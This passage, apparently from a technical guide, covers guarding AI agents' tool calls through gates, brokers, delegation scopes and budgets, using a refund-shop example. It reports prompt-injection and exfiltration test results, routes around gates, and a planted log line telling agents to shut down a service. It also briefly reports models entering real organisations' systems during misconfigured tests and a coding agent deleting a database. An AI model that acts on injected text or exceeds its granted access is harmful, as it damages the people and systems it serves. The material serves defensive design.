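If *X* contains the pair {read, send externally}, the gate blocks email to outsiders after a lookup, as the stricter substitute for rule 6 does. The pair applies in either sequence, so an agent that has already written to the courier cannot then look up an order.

Muruaga proves that no sequence of allowed actions can produce a prohibited outcome if every such outcome requires at least one pair in *X*, the gate evaluates actions one at a time, and *X* stays fixed during the session. The gate blocks whichever action of a pair comes later, because the earlier one is already in *H*. Making *X* complete is the hard part. An agent could read a record, copy it into a new file and send that file to a colleague, and each pair of steps might be legitimate in ordinary work. For these cases, Muruaga also lists longer ordered sequences, and the gate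 blocks the action that would complete one.

Agents often delegate work to other agents, which creates another way around a rule. Muruaga describes an agent's scope as *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*), where *R* is the set of resources it may use, *A* the types of action it may take, *D* the classes of data it may handle, and *X* the prohibited pairs. Two scopes combine as follows:

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

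When agent *pᵢ*₋₁ delegates to agent *pᵢ*, software outside both agents computes the new scope from the delegating agent's scope and the new agent's role:

*S*(*pᵢ*) = *S*(*pᵢ*₋₁) ⊓ *S*_role(*pᵢ*)

When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent keeps only the permissions they share and is bound by the prohibitions of both. For example, the refund agent might be allowed to read orders and send email, and pass a delivery question to an agent whose role covers email and calendar bookings. The second agent may then only send email, and both agents' prohibited pairs apply to it. The session's history also carries over, so the agents cannot evade the composition rule by having one read the record and the other send it. Muruaga also gives each chain of agents delegation budgets, whose ceilings can only decrease.

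#### The attack tests

Muruaga tested the design on AgentDojo, assuming that an attacker already controls the model. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserted the benchmark's malicious call. Muruaga ran 609 combinations of a user task and an attack, each with and without the defence, using Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Attacker's aim | Success without the defence | Success with it |
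|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration (sending data or money out) | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| Destruction (such as deleting files) | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation (such as adding calendar events) | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The undefended rates are below 100% because some attacks need information that the agent had not yet collected. Restrictions on combinations accounted for most of the drop in exfiltration. Destruction and manipulation fell mainly because of another check, which compares each action with the resources and actions declared at the start of the task.

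Eighteen attacks succeeded despite the defence. In 14 of them, the malicious action had the same type as the legitimate task, as when an agent that was supposed to create one calendar event created another. The other four succeeded in deleting files because *X* lacked the pair {read, delete}. The restrictions for that domain had received a perfect score on Muruaga's coverage measure. The measure counts only the prohibited outcomes that the author listed, so it cannot reveal a missing one.

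On a separate benchmark, InjecAgent, the full set of pairs blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but with one pair removed, 39.9% succeeded. The defence was much weaker against attacks that need only one harmful action within the agent's permissions, and 60.4% of those still worked. A refund to the wrong customer is this kind of attack, so the shop would still need conditions on the arguments of each call.

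Classification errors can have the same effect as omissions. On a third benchmark, Muruaga's classifier labelled a tool named "DataExfiltrationTool" as "write" instead of "send externally", and the attacks that used it succeeded.

These results are good evidence that the gate enforces its list even when the model does what the attacker wants. They are weaker evidence about real attackers, because the inserted calls did not adapt to the defence, Muruaga himself designed the adaptive attacks used in a separate test, and all the benchmarks are synthetic. He also wrote the restrictions for each domain. The defence reduced the number of legitimate tasks completed.

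It is also hard to choose how long a session should last. If the refund agent kept one session open all day, its first order lookup would prevent it from writing to the courier until the evening. Starting a new session for each customer solves that problem, but an attacker can then read data in one session and send it in the next. Muruaga's design allows this because it stores each session's history separately.

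### Testing the bundle

Rules often fail because their writers considered too few cases. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules from examples. One set protected only the system files named in the examples. For a household robot, the model turned a rule against pouring liquids in dangerous places into a ban on all pouring, including watering plants. A speed limit for fog or rain applied only in the fast lane.

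The rules stopped 87.26% of risky programs in the coding tests. For the robot, the paper gives 95.56% both as the share of risky cases stopped and as the precision, the share of interventions that were justified. It also reports a recall of 70.96%. Recall is the share of risky cases stopped, so the two figures conflict, and the lower one is safer to rely on.

Even correct rules cover only the risks their writers chose to address. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) used a baseline of three AgentSpec rules, which covered file deletion, web uploads and access to system files. The failures it studied included agents that drifted from their role or rewrote their goal, and none of the three rules covers those.

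Rules in a bundle can also contradict each other. In Cedar this doesn't cause an error, because a forbid policy always overrides a permit, but it can leave a rule with no effect. Suppose a manager adds a policy that forbids all refunds above $500. Approval can no longer release a refund that large, so the approval clause in rule 4 has no effect, although its text hasn't changed. For rules this simple, a solver (a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all hold at once) can detect the problem by checking whether the bundle would allow any approved refund above $500. Ray's undecidability result implies that no such check can work for every rule language.

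The shop also has to test its tests. One way is to break the bundle deliberately and confirm that at least one test fails for each broken variant:

| Broken variant | Test that should expose it |
|---|---|
| Rule 1 uses `<` instead of `<=` | An $80 refund on an unrefunded $80 order no longer goes through |
| Rule 1 omits `context.amount > 0` | A refund of −$300 goes through |
| Rule 2 is missing | A second $80 refund on order A-1042 goes through |
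| Rule 3 ignores the new refund | $250 goes through after $1,780 of refunds |
| Rule 5 omits `context has withdrawn` | An email goes out while the withdrawal list is offline |

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) makes this a condition of release. One of its models represents a governed agent's actions, budget and obligations as a small state machine with 273 reachable states. A program visits every state and checks five invariants. No tool call may run without a single-use token from the gate, and the agent must stay within budget, never grant itself write access and honour its obligations. When the agent forgets a fact, it must also forget everything derived from that fact.

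Soni then supplies five broken versions of the model, and the release fails unless the checker rejects every one. The checker also returns the shortest sequence of steps that leads to a violation. In a related 291-state model of the gate itself, that sequence has four steps for a route around the gate and five for a token used twice.

Exhaustively checking 273 states proves properties of the model, but the running software may differ from the model. Soni reduces this risk by replaying recorded runs through the model of the gate and failing the build if the model rejects one. He acknowledges that the proofs cover only small models and exclude the learned component that scores risk, and that all the results come from his own test suite.

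### Changing the bundle

Raising the daily cap is riskier than lowering it, and both Progent and Soni's system treat the two kinds of change differently. Progent applies a new policy *P*′ automatically if it allows nothing that the old policy *P* did not:

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A solver checks whether each update meets this condition, and any update that doesn't needs approval. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates needed it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for relying on a prompted language model to update its policies, and recommends that a separate, isolated model evaluate each update. The solver check addresses much of this criticism, since a manipulated model can propose wider permissions but cannot put them into effect. However, Progent lets the operator make approval automatic, which removes this protection.

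Soni's system lets an agent propose changes to its own policy. The system can apply a stricter rule automatically once the change passes the tests, but a person must always approve a looser one. The system determines whether a change is stricter or looser without relying on the agent's description. The agent must also predict how its proposal would affect past cases, and the system discards the proposal if the prediction is wrong. Proposals can change thresholds and blocked categories but cannot refer to the tests or the checker.

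Stricter rules can still do harm. If an attacker persuaded the refund agent to propose a daily cap of $0, the change would count as tightening, and no customer would get a refund until someone noticed. A shop could reasonably let the agent propose changes but have a person approve them, whether they tighten or loosen the rules, perhaps with an exception for urgent restrictions that expire after a few hours.

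The gate should log each decision with the version of the bundle that produced it. Soni's records also link each adopted change to the evidence behind it, its test results and whoever approved it, so an investigator can reconstruct why a refund went through. The version should cover both the policies and the code that supplies their facts. If a programmer changed `context.price` from the price paid to the list price, rule 1 would allow larger refunds on discounted orders, but comparing the old and new policy files would show no difference.

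A digital signature makes it possible to detect changes to the bundle between its approval and its use. OPA, for example, can load its policies from a signed file with a revision label and refuse to activate them if the signature is invalid. A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since someone with the key signed it, but not that the rules are correct. The agent must have no access to the key, and someone other than the author should approve each change.

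## Placing the check where the agent cannot avoid it

A signed bundle of correct rules cannot stop a refund that reaches the payment system without passing the gate. Computer scientists faced the same problem when people with different security clearances began to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) advised the US Air Force on how to protect classified data from malicious users with valid accounts. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

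### Three requirements on a reference monitor

Anderson required a checking mechanism that nobody can tamper with, that every access goes through, and that is small enough to analyse and test completely. These requirements depend on each other, because a program that may skip the check becomes part of the security system, and people must then protect and verify it too.

A Honeywell computer of the time met none of the requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs read and wrote files by calling the operating system, which mostly ran with this check suspended. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify and testers had broken into it several times.

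The refund tool is in a similar position to that operating system. It acts for whichever customer is talking to the agent, but its credential can refund any order. If Ana persuades the agent to refund Ben's order, the tool has the authority to do it, although Ana does not. This is the confused deputy problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) explains that the problem recurs with agents because one party requests the task, another chooses the action and a third may hold the credential. It recommends checking at each tool call whether the person behind the call delegated that action, instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) had likewise already called for operating systems to use only the data and programs available to the user they were serving.

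### One refund, from proposal to record

Two recent designs cover the whole path of a checked call. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate of the same name, which Fatmi's company develops. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a broker, a component that carries out approved actions so that the agent never has to.

Ana's $80 refund on order A-1042 starts as a tool call. The gate first converts the call into a standard form, because a model may write the amount as 80 one day and "80.00" the next, and may put the fields in any order. Faramesh fixes the names, types and order of the fields, fills in defaults and drops the model's explanation. The refund might become:

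```json
{"actor":"refunds","amount_cents":8000,"currency":"USD",
 "operation":"refund","order":"A-1042"}
```

Faramesh then computes a hash of this text, a short fingerprint that in practice no other text shares.

The conversion can introduce errors. If it dropped the currency, refunds of 80 dollars and 80 pounds would have the same hash, and a permit for one would also allow the other. The payment tool should also receive the standard form, not the agent's original text. Otherwise the gate may check one request while the tool carries out another.

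Next, the gate evaluates the standard form against the rules and the current records, and returns permit, deny or defer. A deferred refund waits for a person. In Faramesh, the person's approval changes the recorded state, and the gate evaluates the refund again before any money is released. If other refunds have used up the day's $2,000 in the meantime, rule 3 still blocks this one.

A permitted refund needs a credential, the key or token that the payment system accepts as authority to move money. In He and Yu's design, the agent holds no such credential. It holds a signed certificate for the approved action and submits this to the broker. Their examples are changes to cloud systems, such as opening a port in a firewall, but the same fields would suit a refund:

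| Field in the certificate | For Ana's refund | What the broker checks |
|---|---|---|
| Operation, target and parameters | Refund 8,000 cents on A-1042 | The request matches |
| Evidence used for the decision | Paid 8,000, refunded 0 | The live record still agrees |
| Validity period | 10:00 to 10:05 | The current time falls within it |
| Policy version | Bundle 14 | This version is still in force |
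| Revocation number | 31 | The shop has not raised the number since |
| Nonce (a single-use value) | A random number | No earlier request has used it |
| Signature | The gate's | The signature is valid |

The revocation number allows the shop to cancel every outstanding certificate at once by adding one to it.

If all the checks pass, the broker obtains a credential for this operation only. On Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, the credential lasts 60 seconds. On AWS it lasts 900 seconds, the shortest AWS allows. A payment provider might be able to restrict a credential to refunds but not to $80 on one order. In that case the broker must check the amount as it forwards the call. If the broker cannot enforce one of the certificate's limits, it refuses the request.

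After the call, the broker signs a record of the outcome. If the broker refuses the call, it produces a different record that names the failed check, so an investigator can tell a refund the broker blocked from one the payment system rejected.

These steps add little delay to a refund. In He and Yu's tests, the broker added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to a change on Kubernetes and 136.9 milliseconds on AWS, mostly to read the target's current state and obtain the credential. (Their text gives 105.2 milliseconds for the AWS credential, but the breakdown that adds up to the total gives 46.7.) Fatmi reports a median of 2.24 milliseconds for Faramesh's decision on a single workstation.

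### When the request or the order changes

The certificate must fix the exact arguments. If it named only the tool and the order, the agent could get approval for $80 and then ask the broker for $800. He and Yu describe a more serious version, in which an agent gets a certificate to restart a service and uses it to request the deletion of a database. The broker compares the request with the certificate and refuses.

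Each approval should also work only once. Faramesh executes a request with a given hash only once unless the policy allows repeats. In a test with a million copies of one request, spread over 64 parallel workers, there were no duplicate executions. The broker uses the nonce instead. If the shop legitimately sends the courier an identical reminder every Monday, Faramesh would treat the second one as a duplicate unless the shop had marked it as repeatable. The broker would accept it with a new certificate, which has its own nonce. Neither method replaces rule 2, because a second refund of $79 on Ana's order would have a different hash and could get its own certificate.

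Even an exact approval can go out of date. Suppose the gate approves Ana's $80 refund at 10:00, and at 10:02 an employee who doesn't know about it refunds her $50 by hand. If the broker pays the $80 at 10:03, Ana receives $130 for an $80 order. The payment breaks rules 1 and 2, even though the approval was correct when the gate issued it.

The broker therefore reads the order again before paying and compares it with the evidence in the certificate. The refund may go ahead only if:

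distance(relevant facts at approval, relevant facts now) ≤ *ε*

Here *ε* is the tolerance for change. For the refund, the relevant facts are the price paid and the amount already refunded, and *ε* should be zero. The employee's $50 would then void the certificate, and the agent would have to ask for a new decision.

Choosing the relevant facts takes care, since a corrected delivery address should not void a refund. With zero tolerance, He and Yu's broker rejected every request whose target had changed at all, or 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload. Some of these rejections were probably false blocks, because the changes included edits to descriptions and labels.

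A short gap remains between the broker's last look at the order and the payment. He and Yu acknowledge that cloud systems can also return slightly old data. The shop can close the gap in its own database by making the check and the change a single operation:

```sql
UPDATE orders
SET refunded_cents = 8000
WHERE id = 'A-1042'
  AND refunded_cents = 0
  AND paid_cents >= 8000;
```

If the record already contains the employee's refund, this command changes nothing, and the shop sends no money. If the command succeeds, the employee's software should refuse a second refund for the same reason.

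If the broker crashes just after calling the payment provider, it may not have recorded whether the money went out. Trying again could pay Ana twice, and giving up could leave her unpaid. The broker therefore sends a token derived from the certificate with each call, and after restarting it asks the provider whether a call with that token succeeded. He and Yu crashed the broker 50 times. The 25 crashes before the call caused no change to the target, and after the other 25 the broker recovered the correct outcome without repeating any change. If a provider offers no such lookup, the broker treats the certificate as used, and the agent must request a new one. Issuing a new certificate for a refund is safe only if the shop's records show whether Ana was paid.

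For Rule 5, the gate has to check the live list of withdrawals at the moment of sending, because the broker's revocation number can be out of date. The broker refreshes its copy of that number every five seconds, and in tests a revocation took up to 5.2 seconds to take effect. If the shop relied on that number for withdrawals, an email to Ana could go out just after she withdrew access.

### Where to put the gate

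The same refund passes through the agent's own program, the network, the tool server and the payment system, and a check could sit at any of these points. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, uses several of them together in a design for agents that manage Kubernetes systems. The options compare as follows:

| Place | What it can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
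| Inside the agent framework | Arguments, session history, the user's request | Anything, if code in the same program alters or skips the check |
| Tool gateway | Arguments, session history, the user's identity | Calls that take another route |
| Target system | Arguments and live records, for every caller | Context from earlier in the session |
| Network or operating system | Destinations, files and running programs | A wrong amount sent to a permitted destination |

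A check inside the framework is the easiest to install. Fatmi offers one as the fastest way to run Faramesh, but notes that it assumes nobody has compromised the machine. An agent that can write and run code in the same environment may be able to change the check, which would break Anderson's rule against tampering. This placement catches mistakes but is a poor defence against a hijacked agent.

Podala Narasimha puts the main check in a gateway, a separate server between the agent and its tools. The agent's software can connect only to the gateway, the model provider and the DNS service. The tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials. For each call, the gateway sends the tool's name, its arguments and the identities involved to a policy engine such as OPA or Cedar.

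The gateway also addresses the confused deputy problem. It exchanges the user's login token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent, and the tool server allows only what both of them may do. In the shop, a token from Ana's login would give the agent access to her orders but not Ben's.

Tools can change after someone has approved them, so the gateway keeps a hash of each tool's description and input format, and suspends a tool server if either changes. That check would not detect a change in a tool's behaviour if its description and input format stayed the same, so the design also requires signed software for the tool servers.

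In this design, the target system repeats some of the gateway's checks. Kubernetes receives all changes through one central server, which can reject a change based on its content. For example, it can stop agents from shutting down a program by setting its number of running copies to zero. The check applies even if someone steals a token and contacts the server directly. The shop's equivalent is the condition in the database command, which applies to employees as well as to the agent. But the database cannot detect that the agent read a customer's record ten minutes before writing to the courier, so a rule about that combination belongs in the gateway.

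Podala Narasimha illustrates the layers with an attacker who plants a line in a system log telling any agent that reads it to shut down a shop's checkout program. One agent, which has no power to act, reads the log and passes a summary to a second agent as quoted data. If the second agent obeys the instruction anyway, the gateway blocks the call. If someone has misconfigured the gateway, the central server rejects the change. Podala Narasimha counts three independent barriers, but the first depends on how a model treats quoted text, so only two are hard limits.

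The sample policy for the last barrier, on the central server, applies only to accounts in the agents' own section of the system. But in this design the tool servers make the changes, from accounts in a different section, so an operator who copied the sample unchanged would leave those calls without a second check. Elsewhere the paper says that the policies should cover both kinds of account. It reports no measurements, but it proposes switching off the upper layers one at a time and confirming that the next one still blocks the action, which would expose this mistake.

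None of these designs fully meets Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small. The broker has about 4,200 lines of code, which a few people could review line by line. But it depends on a database, a revocation service and the cloud provider's permission system, and a flaw in any of them could undermine its checks. The Kubernetes design also relies on the operating system's core, which is far larger than the system Anderson considered impossible to verify.

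### Routes around the gate

He and Yu prove that an agent cannot change a protected system without a valid certificate, but the proof assumes that the agent has no credential of its own and that the system rejects changes from anyone except the broker. The people who configure the surrounding systems have to make both assumptions true, because the broker's code can't.

A tool that runs general code is a common weak point. Once the gate approves a request to run a program, it does not check the program's individual actions, so its conditions on refund amounts do not apply to any refunds the program issues. Checking the program's text in advance is unreliable because the same action can be written in different ways, and a rule against one can miss another.

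What the program can do depends on its credentials and its network routes. The payment system refuses the program's requests if they carry no valid credential, and never receives them if there is no route. A standing credential, which stays valid between tasks, gives the program authority that no gate has checked. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed only one call to the cloud provider, which must have accepted the credential sent with it.

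In Podala Narasimha's design, code written by an agent runs in a temporary sandbox, an isolated environment with no credentials and normally no outside connections. An extra layer separates the sandbox from the operating system's core, and a monitoring program kills any process that tries to open a credential file. The agent itself still needs its connection to the model provider, so any personal data in the conversation goes to the provider. The remedy is to keep such data out of the conversation.

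Credentials don't protect outside systems that accept requests from anyone or have security weaknesses. The agent's operator can't install a check on another company's server, so it has to control the agent's outgoing connections. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests.

The agents had internet access that the tests should not have given them. Blocking all outgoing connections except those the test required would have prevented this, whatever the models believed about their targets. Before each run, operators can also try to reach an outside address from within the test environment and cancel the run if they succeed.

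The developers, He and Yu, tested their broker with nine kinds of invalid request or fault, with 1,000 cases of each, and it rejected all of them. This is good evidence that the broker performs its checks, but not that a company using it has avoided such configuration errors and closed every other route.

Fatmi's results are harder to interpret because Fatmi reports that every attempt to avoid Faramesh failed, but also gives a coverage of 99.93% in normal operation. By the paper's definition of coverage, about 7 in every 10,000 attempts ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the shortfall to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the test, but this does not explain why any of those attempts ran. The design also depends on every tool refusing calls without a permit, so a shop would have to test each tool for this.

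### When the gate stops working

If the gate fails, no action can go ahead, because every action must pass through it. Faramesh denies or defers a call when the gate crashes, times out or cannot find its policy. He and Yu's broker refuses requests once it has failed to refresh the revocation number for five seconds. They ran three copies of the broker so that one could fail safely, but all three used the same database. They acknowledge that a broker outage would block all of the agent's changes.

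For refunds, failing closed is clearly better than failing open. Suppose the shop's gate works 99.9% of the time. Failing closed would block refunds for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and most of the affected customers would get their money later. Failing open would suspend the $2,000 daily cap and every other rule for the same 43 minutes, and an attacker who could crash the gate could choose when those minutes began.

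The choice is harder where inaction does damage. An agent that adds servers when traffic rises could cause an outage if it had to wait for a broken gate. One answer is a simple fallback that needs no agent, such as a fixed rule that adds servers up to a set maximum.

Operators can also choose a response for each type of action. During an outage, the shop could let the agent keep reading orders, queue refunds and hold all email. When the gate is working again, it must check the queued refunds against current records, because employees may have paid some by hand. Failing closed also lets attackers stop all refunds by overloading the gate. Limiting how many requests each agent may send makes this harder. For work that cannot wait, He and Yu keep a separate emergency path for authorised people, with credentials that no agent can use.

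## Budgets on money, tokens, actions and damage

Rule 3 caps refunds at $2,000 a day. This is a budget, meaning a cumulative limit on something the agent uses up. Budgets can also cover tool calls, time, possible damage, or tokens, the pieces of text that model providers bill for. Ray's automata can enforce such limits exactly. Budgets usually fail because the system counts usage too late or misses some of it.

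### Four kinds of limit

Let *xₖ* be the cost of the agent's *k*-th action. The shop's six rules include no rate limits or circuit breakers, so the amounts given for them below are examples.

| Limit | The gate allows action *k* only if | In the shop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action cap | *xₖ* ≤ *c* | No refund above $500 without approval | Any number of smaller refunds |
| Cumulative cap | *x*₁ + … + *xₖ* ≤ *B* | $2,000 a day | Spending the whole budget in a minute |
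| Rate limit | *N* ≤ *r*, where *N* counts the actions in the last *w* minutes, including this one | 20 refunds in 60 minutes | Large amounts, or a slow drain |
| Circuit breaker | *F* < *f*, where *F* counts the failures among the last *n* attempts | Fewer than 5 failures in 10 attempts | Harmful actions that succeed |

Once a circuit breaker trips, it blocks everything until a person resets it or a set time passes. Podala Narasimha recommends using circuit breakers alongside rate limits and budget caps, because an agent that repairs servers can get stuck restarting the same program. Each restart is permitted and costs little, so a spending cap might take hours to stop the agent.

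A daily cap also depends on how the gate defines a day. If the total resets at midnight, the agent can refund $2,000 at 23:59 and another $2,000 at 00:01. A rolling window prevents this by adding up refunds from the previous 24 hours, but the gate must then store the time of each refund.

The cap limits the shop's loss for each day of an attack. If someone hijacks the agent and nobody notices for three days, the loss can reach $6,000.

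### How many actions a budget allows

If every action costs at least *m*, and *m* is above zero, a budget *B* also limits the number of actions *n*:

*n* × *m* ≤ *x*₁ + … + *xₙ* ≤ *B*, so *n* ≤ *B* / *m*

With a minimum refund of $5, the shop's agent can issue at most 400 refunds a day. If the minimum were one cent, the limit would be 200,000.

Under rule 3, order lookups and refunds that the gate blocks use none of the budget, so the agent could repeat either one forever. The shop can prevent this by adding a second budget and deducting one unit from it for every attempted action, whether or not the gate allows it.

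The gate also has to count requests to the model, because an agent with no tool calls left can keep generating text at the shop's expense. In *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems*, Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026) keep separate counters for model requests and tool calls, and check the relevant counter before each request or call starts.

Nobody can reliably predict an agent's total cost by reading its code. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) explains that an ordinary program's behaviour mainly follows code written beforehand, whereas an agent works out what to do as it runs.

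### Two refunds at the same moment

Suppose the shop has refunded $1,900 today, and two $80 refunds arrive together, one for Ana and one for another customer, Dina. A separate copy of the gate's code handles each. Each copy reads a total of $1,900, calculates a new total of $1,980 and allows its refund. The shop has now paid out $2,060.

The records may not show the breach. If each copy saves the total it calculated, the stored figure is $1,980, and the gate will allow another $20.

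The remedy is to set the money aside before paying. The gate keeps one figure for money spent and another for money reserved, and every payment goes through some of these steps:

```
reserve(id, maximum):
    if spent + reserved + maximum > limit: block
    add maximum to reserved
    record id as "held" with this maximum

commit(id, actual):              # the money has moved
    if id is not "held": stop
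    subtract its maximum from reserved
    add actual to spent
    record id as "settled"

release(id):                     # the money certainly has not moved
    if id is not "held": stop
    subtract its maximum from reserved
    record id as "released"
```

Each step must be atomic, meaning no other step can read or change the figures while it runs. A database can guarantee this even when several copies of the gate run on different machines.

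If Ana's request comes first, the gate calculates $1,900 + $0 + $80 = $1,980 and reserves her $80. For Dina, it calculates $1,900 + $80 + $80 = $2,060 and blocks the refund. If Ana's payment succeeds, the gate moves her $80 from reserved to spent. If the payment provider rejects it, the gate releases the $80, and Dina's refund can go through on a second attempt.

The total of spent and reserved money can never exceed the limit. Reserving money adds to the total only if the new total stays within the limit, releasing it lowers the total, and committing it cannot raise the total as long as the actual cost is no more than the amount reserved. Checking that an id is still "held" prevents a repeated message from releasing the same money twice. A refund reserved just before midnight should count towards the day of the reservation, even if the payment goes out after midnight.

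Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested this kind of race with sub-agents that drew on one budget at the same time. An unprotected Python program exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. With a lock, which lets only one sub-agent at a time update the counter, it never did. Khan's library, written in the language Rust, guards against a programmer forgetting the lock. The compiler rejects any program that copies a budget or keeps using one after handing it to a sub-agent. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter kept to the budget just as well as the library.

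### When a payment times out

Sometimes the gate reserves $80, sends the payment and gets no response. The money may or may not have moved. Releasing the reservation could let the shop exceed its cap, so the gate should keep the $80 on hold while it checks the payment's status with the provider, as He and Yu's broker does after a crash.

If the provider replies "no such payment", the original request may still be on its way. The gate can safely release the money only if the provider confirms that it will never process the request, for example because it has cancelled it. If the provider cannot give a definite answer, the gate should count the full $80 as spent.

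*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, follows the same rule. It releases a reservation only when it has established that the operation never started. When an operation may have happened and no better measurement exists, it counts the maximum as used. It also keeps unresolved reservations in permanent storage so they survive a crash. A quick preliminary check, which reserves nothing, can reject requests that clearly don't fit the budget, but on its own it would let both $80 refunds through.

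Counting doubtful payments as spent can use up the budget on payments that never went through. If ten $80 refunds time out while the provider is down, they take up $800 of the day's $2,000 budget, even though none of those customers may have been paid.

### Reserving money for a model call

The gate knows the size of a refund before it pays, but it does not know how long a model's reply will be. It can reserve the most that the reply could cost:

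maximum cost = input tokens × input price + output limit × output price

Suppose a model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. For a request with 10,000 input tokens and a limit of 4,000 output tokens, the gate reserves 3 + 6 = 9 cents. If the reply is 500 tokens long, the call costs 3.75 cents, and the gate releases the other 5.25.

Counting input tokens exactly takes time, so Khan's default method estimates them from the length of the text and adds a safety margin. Over 5,190 calls, it reserved a mean of 6.2 times the actual cost and a median of 2.5 times. At the mean ratio, a call that will cost 20 cents needs $1.24 in the budget, so the gate rejects it if only $1 is left. Using the provider's token counter brought the ratio close to 1 but added roughly one to two seconds to each call.

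The formula also works only if the provider enforces the output limit. Khan warns that for some reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, providers bill for hidden tokens that the limit does not cover. For those models, he advises using the provider's own controls on reasoning first and keeping the reservation as a second defence. The gap is serious because many of the models companies now use for agents reason this way.

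### Caps that take effect late

A cap enforced in code can still allow overspending. Strands Agents lets developers limit turns and tokens, where a turn is one call to the model plus any tool calls that follow. The framework checks these limits at the start of each turn, after all tools requested in the previous turn have run to completion. If one reply requests 30 refunds, a turn limit will not stop any of them.

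The documentation describes the token limits as soft, because a single large reply can overshoot them. If *u* is the most that one turn can use, a check between turns guarantees only that:

total use < *B* + *u*

The overshoot tends to be largest late in a task. Every model call includes the earlier conversation, so an agent that adds 1,000 tokens per turn sends about 1,000 on the first call and 20,000 on the twentieth. The total after *n* turns is about 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2, or 210,000 tokens after 20 turns and 820,000 after 40. Doubling the number of turns can therefore roughly quadruple token use.

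The limits in Strands Agents also apply per invocation, and the counters restart each time. If the shop's website invokes the agent for every customer message, a customer who sends 50 messages gets 50 fresh budgets. These limits are useful for ending a loop, but a daily budget has to be stored somewhere that persists between invocations and that the agent cannot reset.

A pause for human approval can cause the same problem. If an agent may make ten tool calls and the software resets the counter after each approval, the agent could make 60 calls over five pauses. The person approving the actions may not know that each approval also renews the budget. In tests of Touba, a language for programming agents, Lo and colleagues confirmed that the count stayed the same through a pause and an approved restart. They also limited an agent to one tool call. The agent registered an invoice and then tried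 to do so again, but the software refused the second call and left the first invoice in the register.

The shop also has to decide whether a refund waiting for approval should reserve money. If it does, three fraudulent requests for $600 each would tie up $1,800 of the daily budget, leaving $200 for everyone else. It is better to reserve the money after a person approves, when the gate evaluates the refund again anyway.

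### A bill for $2,150

Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent frameworks and found 63 confirmed reports of overspending between 2023 and 2026. In the most expensive case, one user reported about $2,150 of unintended charges, a figure nobody has audited.

The wider catalogue has 110 entries because it also includes feature requests and problems that the frameworks' developers acknowledged. The largest group, 27 entries, involves agents that kept retrying something. Another 11 involve budgets that failed when an agent handed work to several sub-agents. Khan looked for projects with budget problems, so the catalogue shows that many frameworks have them but not how often agents overspend.

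### Knight Capital and the market access rule

A trading program that did not use a language model caused a far larger and better documented loss. On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost control of the software that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

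The program, called SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones. One of its old functions originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using the function in 2003, moved the counter elsewhere in the program in 2005, and never tested whether the function still worked. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had switched on the old function. When customers' orders arrived with that setting, the eighth server ran the old function, which no longer had a working counter.

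SMARS made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight had limits, but they didn't stop these 212 orders. A per-action cap kept the price of an order within 9.5% of the market price, but it didn't apply to these orders and would not have limited their number. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes. At an even pace, that is about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have taken effect almost immediately.

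Some of Knight's other position limits did not count outstanding orders, the same mistake as checking a refund against money spent but not money reserved. The main monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened. It raised no alarm, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing but could not quickly tell where they came from. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

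The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of failure in November 2010. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits before they reach the market. The limits apply to each customer's total and to the broker's own total. Brokers must also review their controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year.

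Knight had several controls, but orders had already passed them when the error arose in SMARS. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate controls at the last point before orders reached the market. It also criticised the firm for not comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

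The shop's equivalent of the last point before the market is the call to the payment provider. A counter inside the agent's own program could fail as Knight's did, through an update unrelated to refunds. The comparison with stock trading is limited because a stock order consists of a few well-defined numbers, while much of the harm an agent can do has no obvious price.

### Passing a budget to another agent

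When one agent delegates to another, the budget has to follow the work. Muruaga sets six ceilings at the start of a session:

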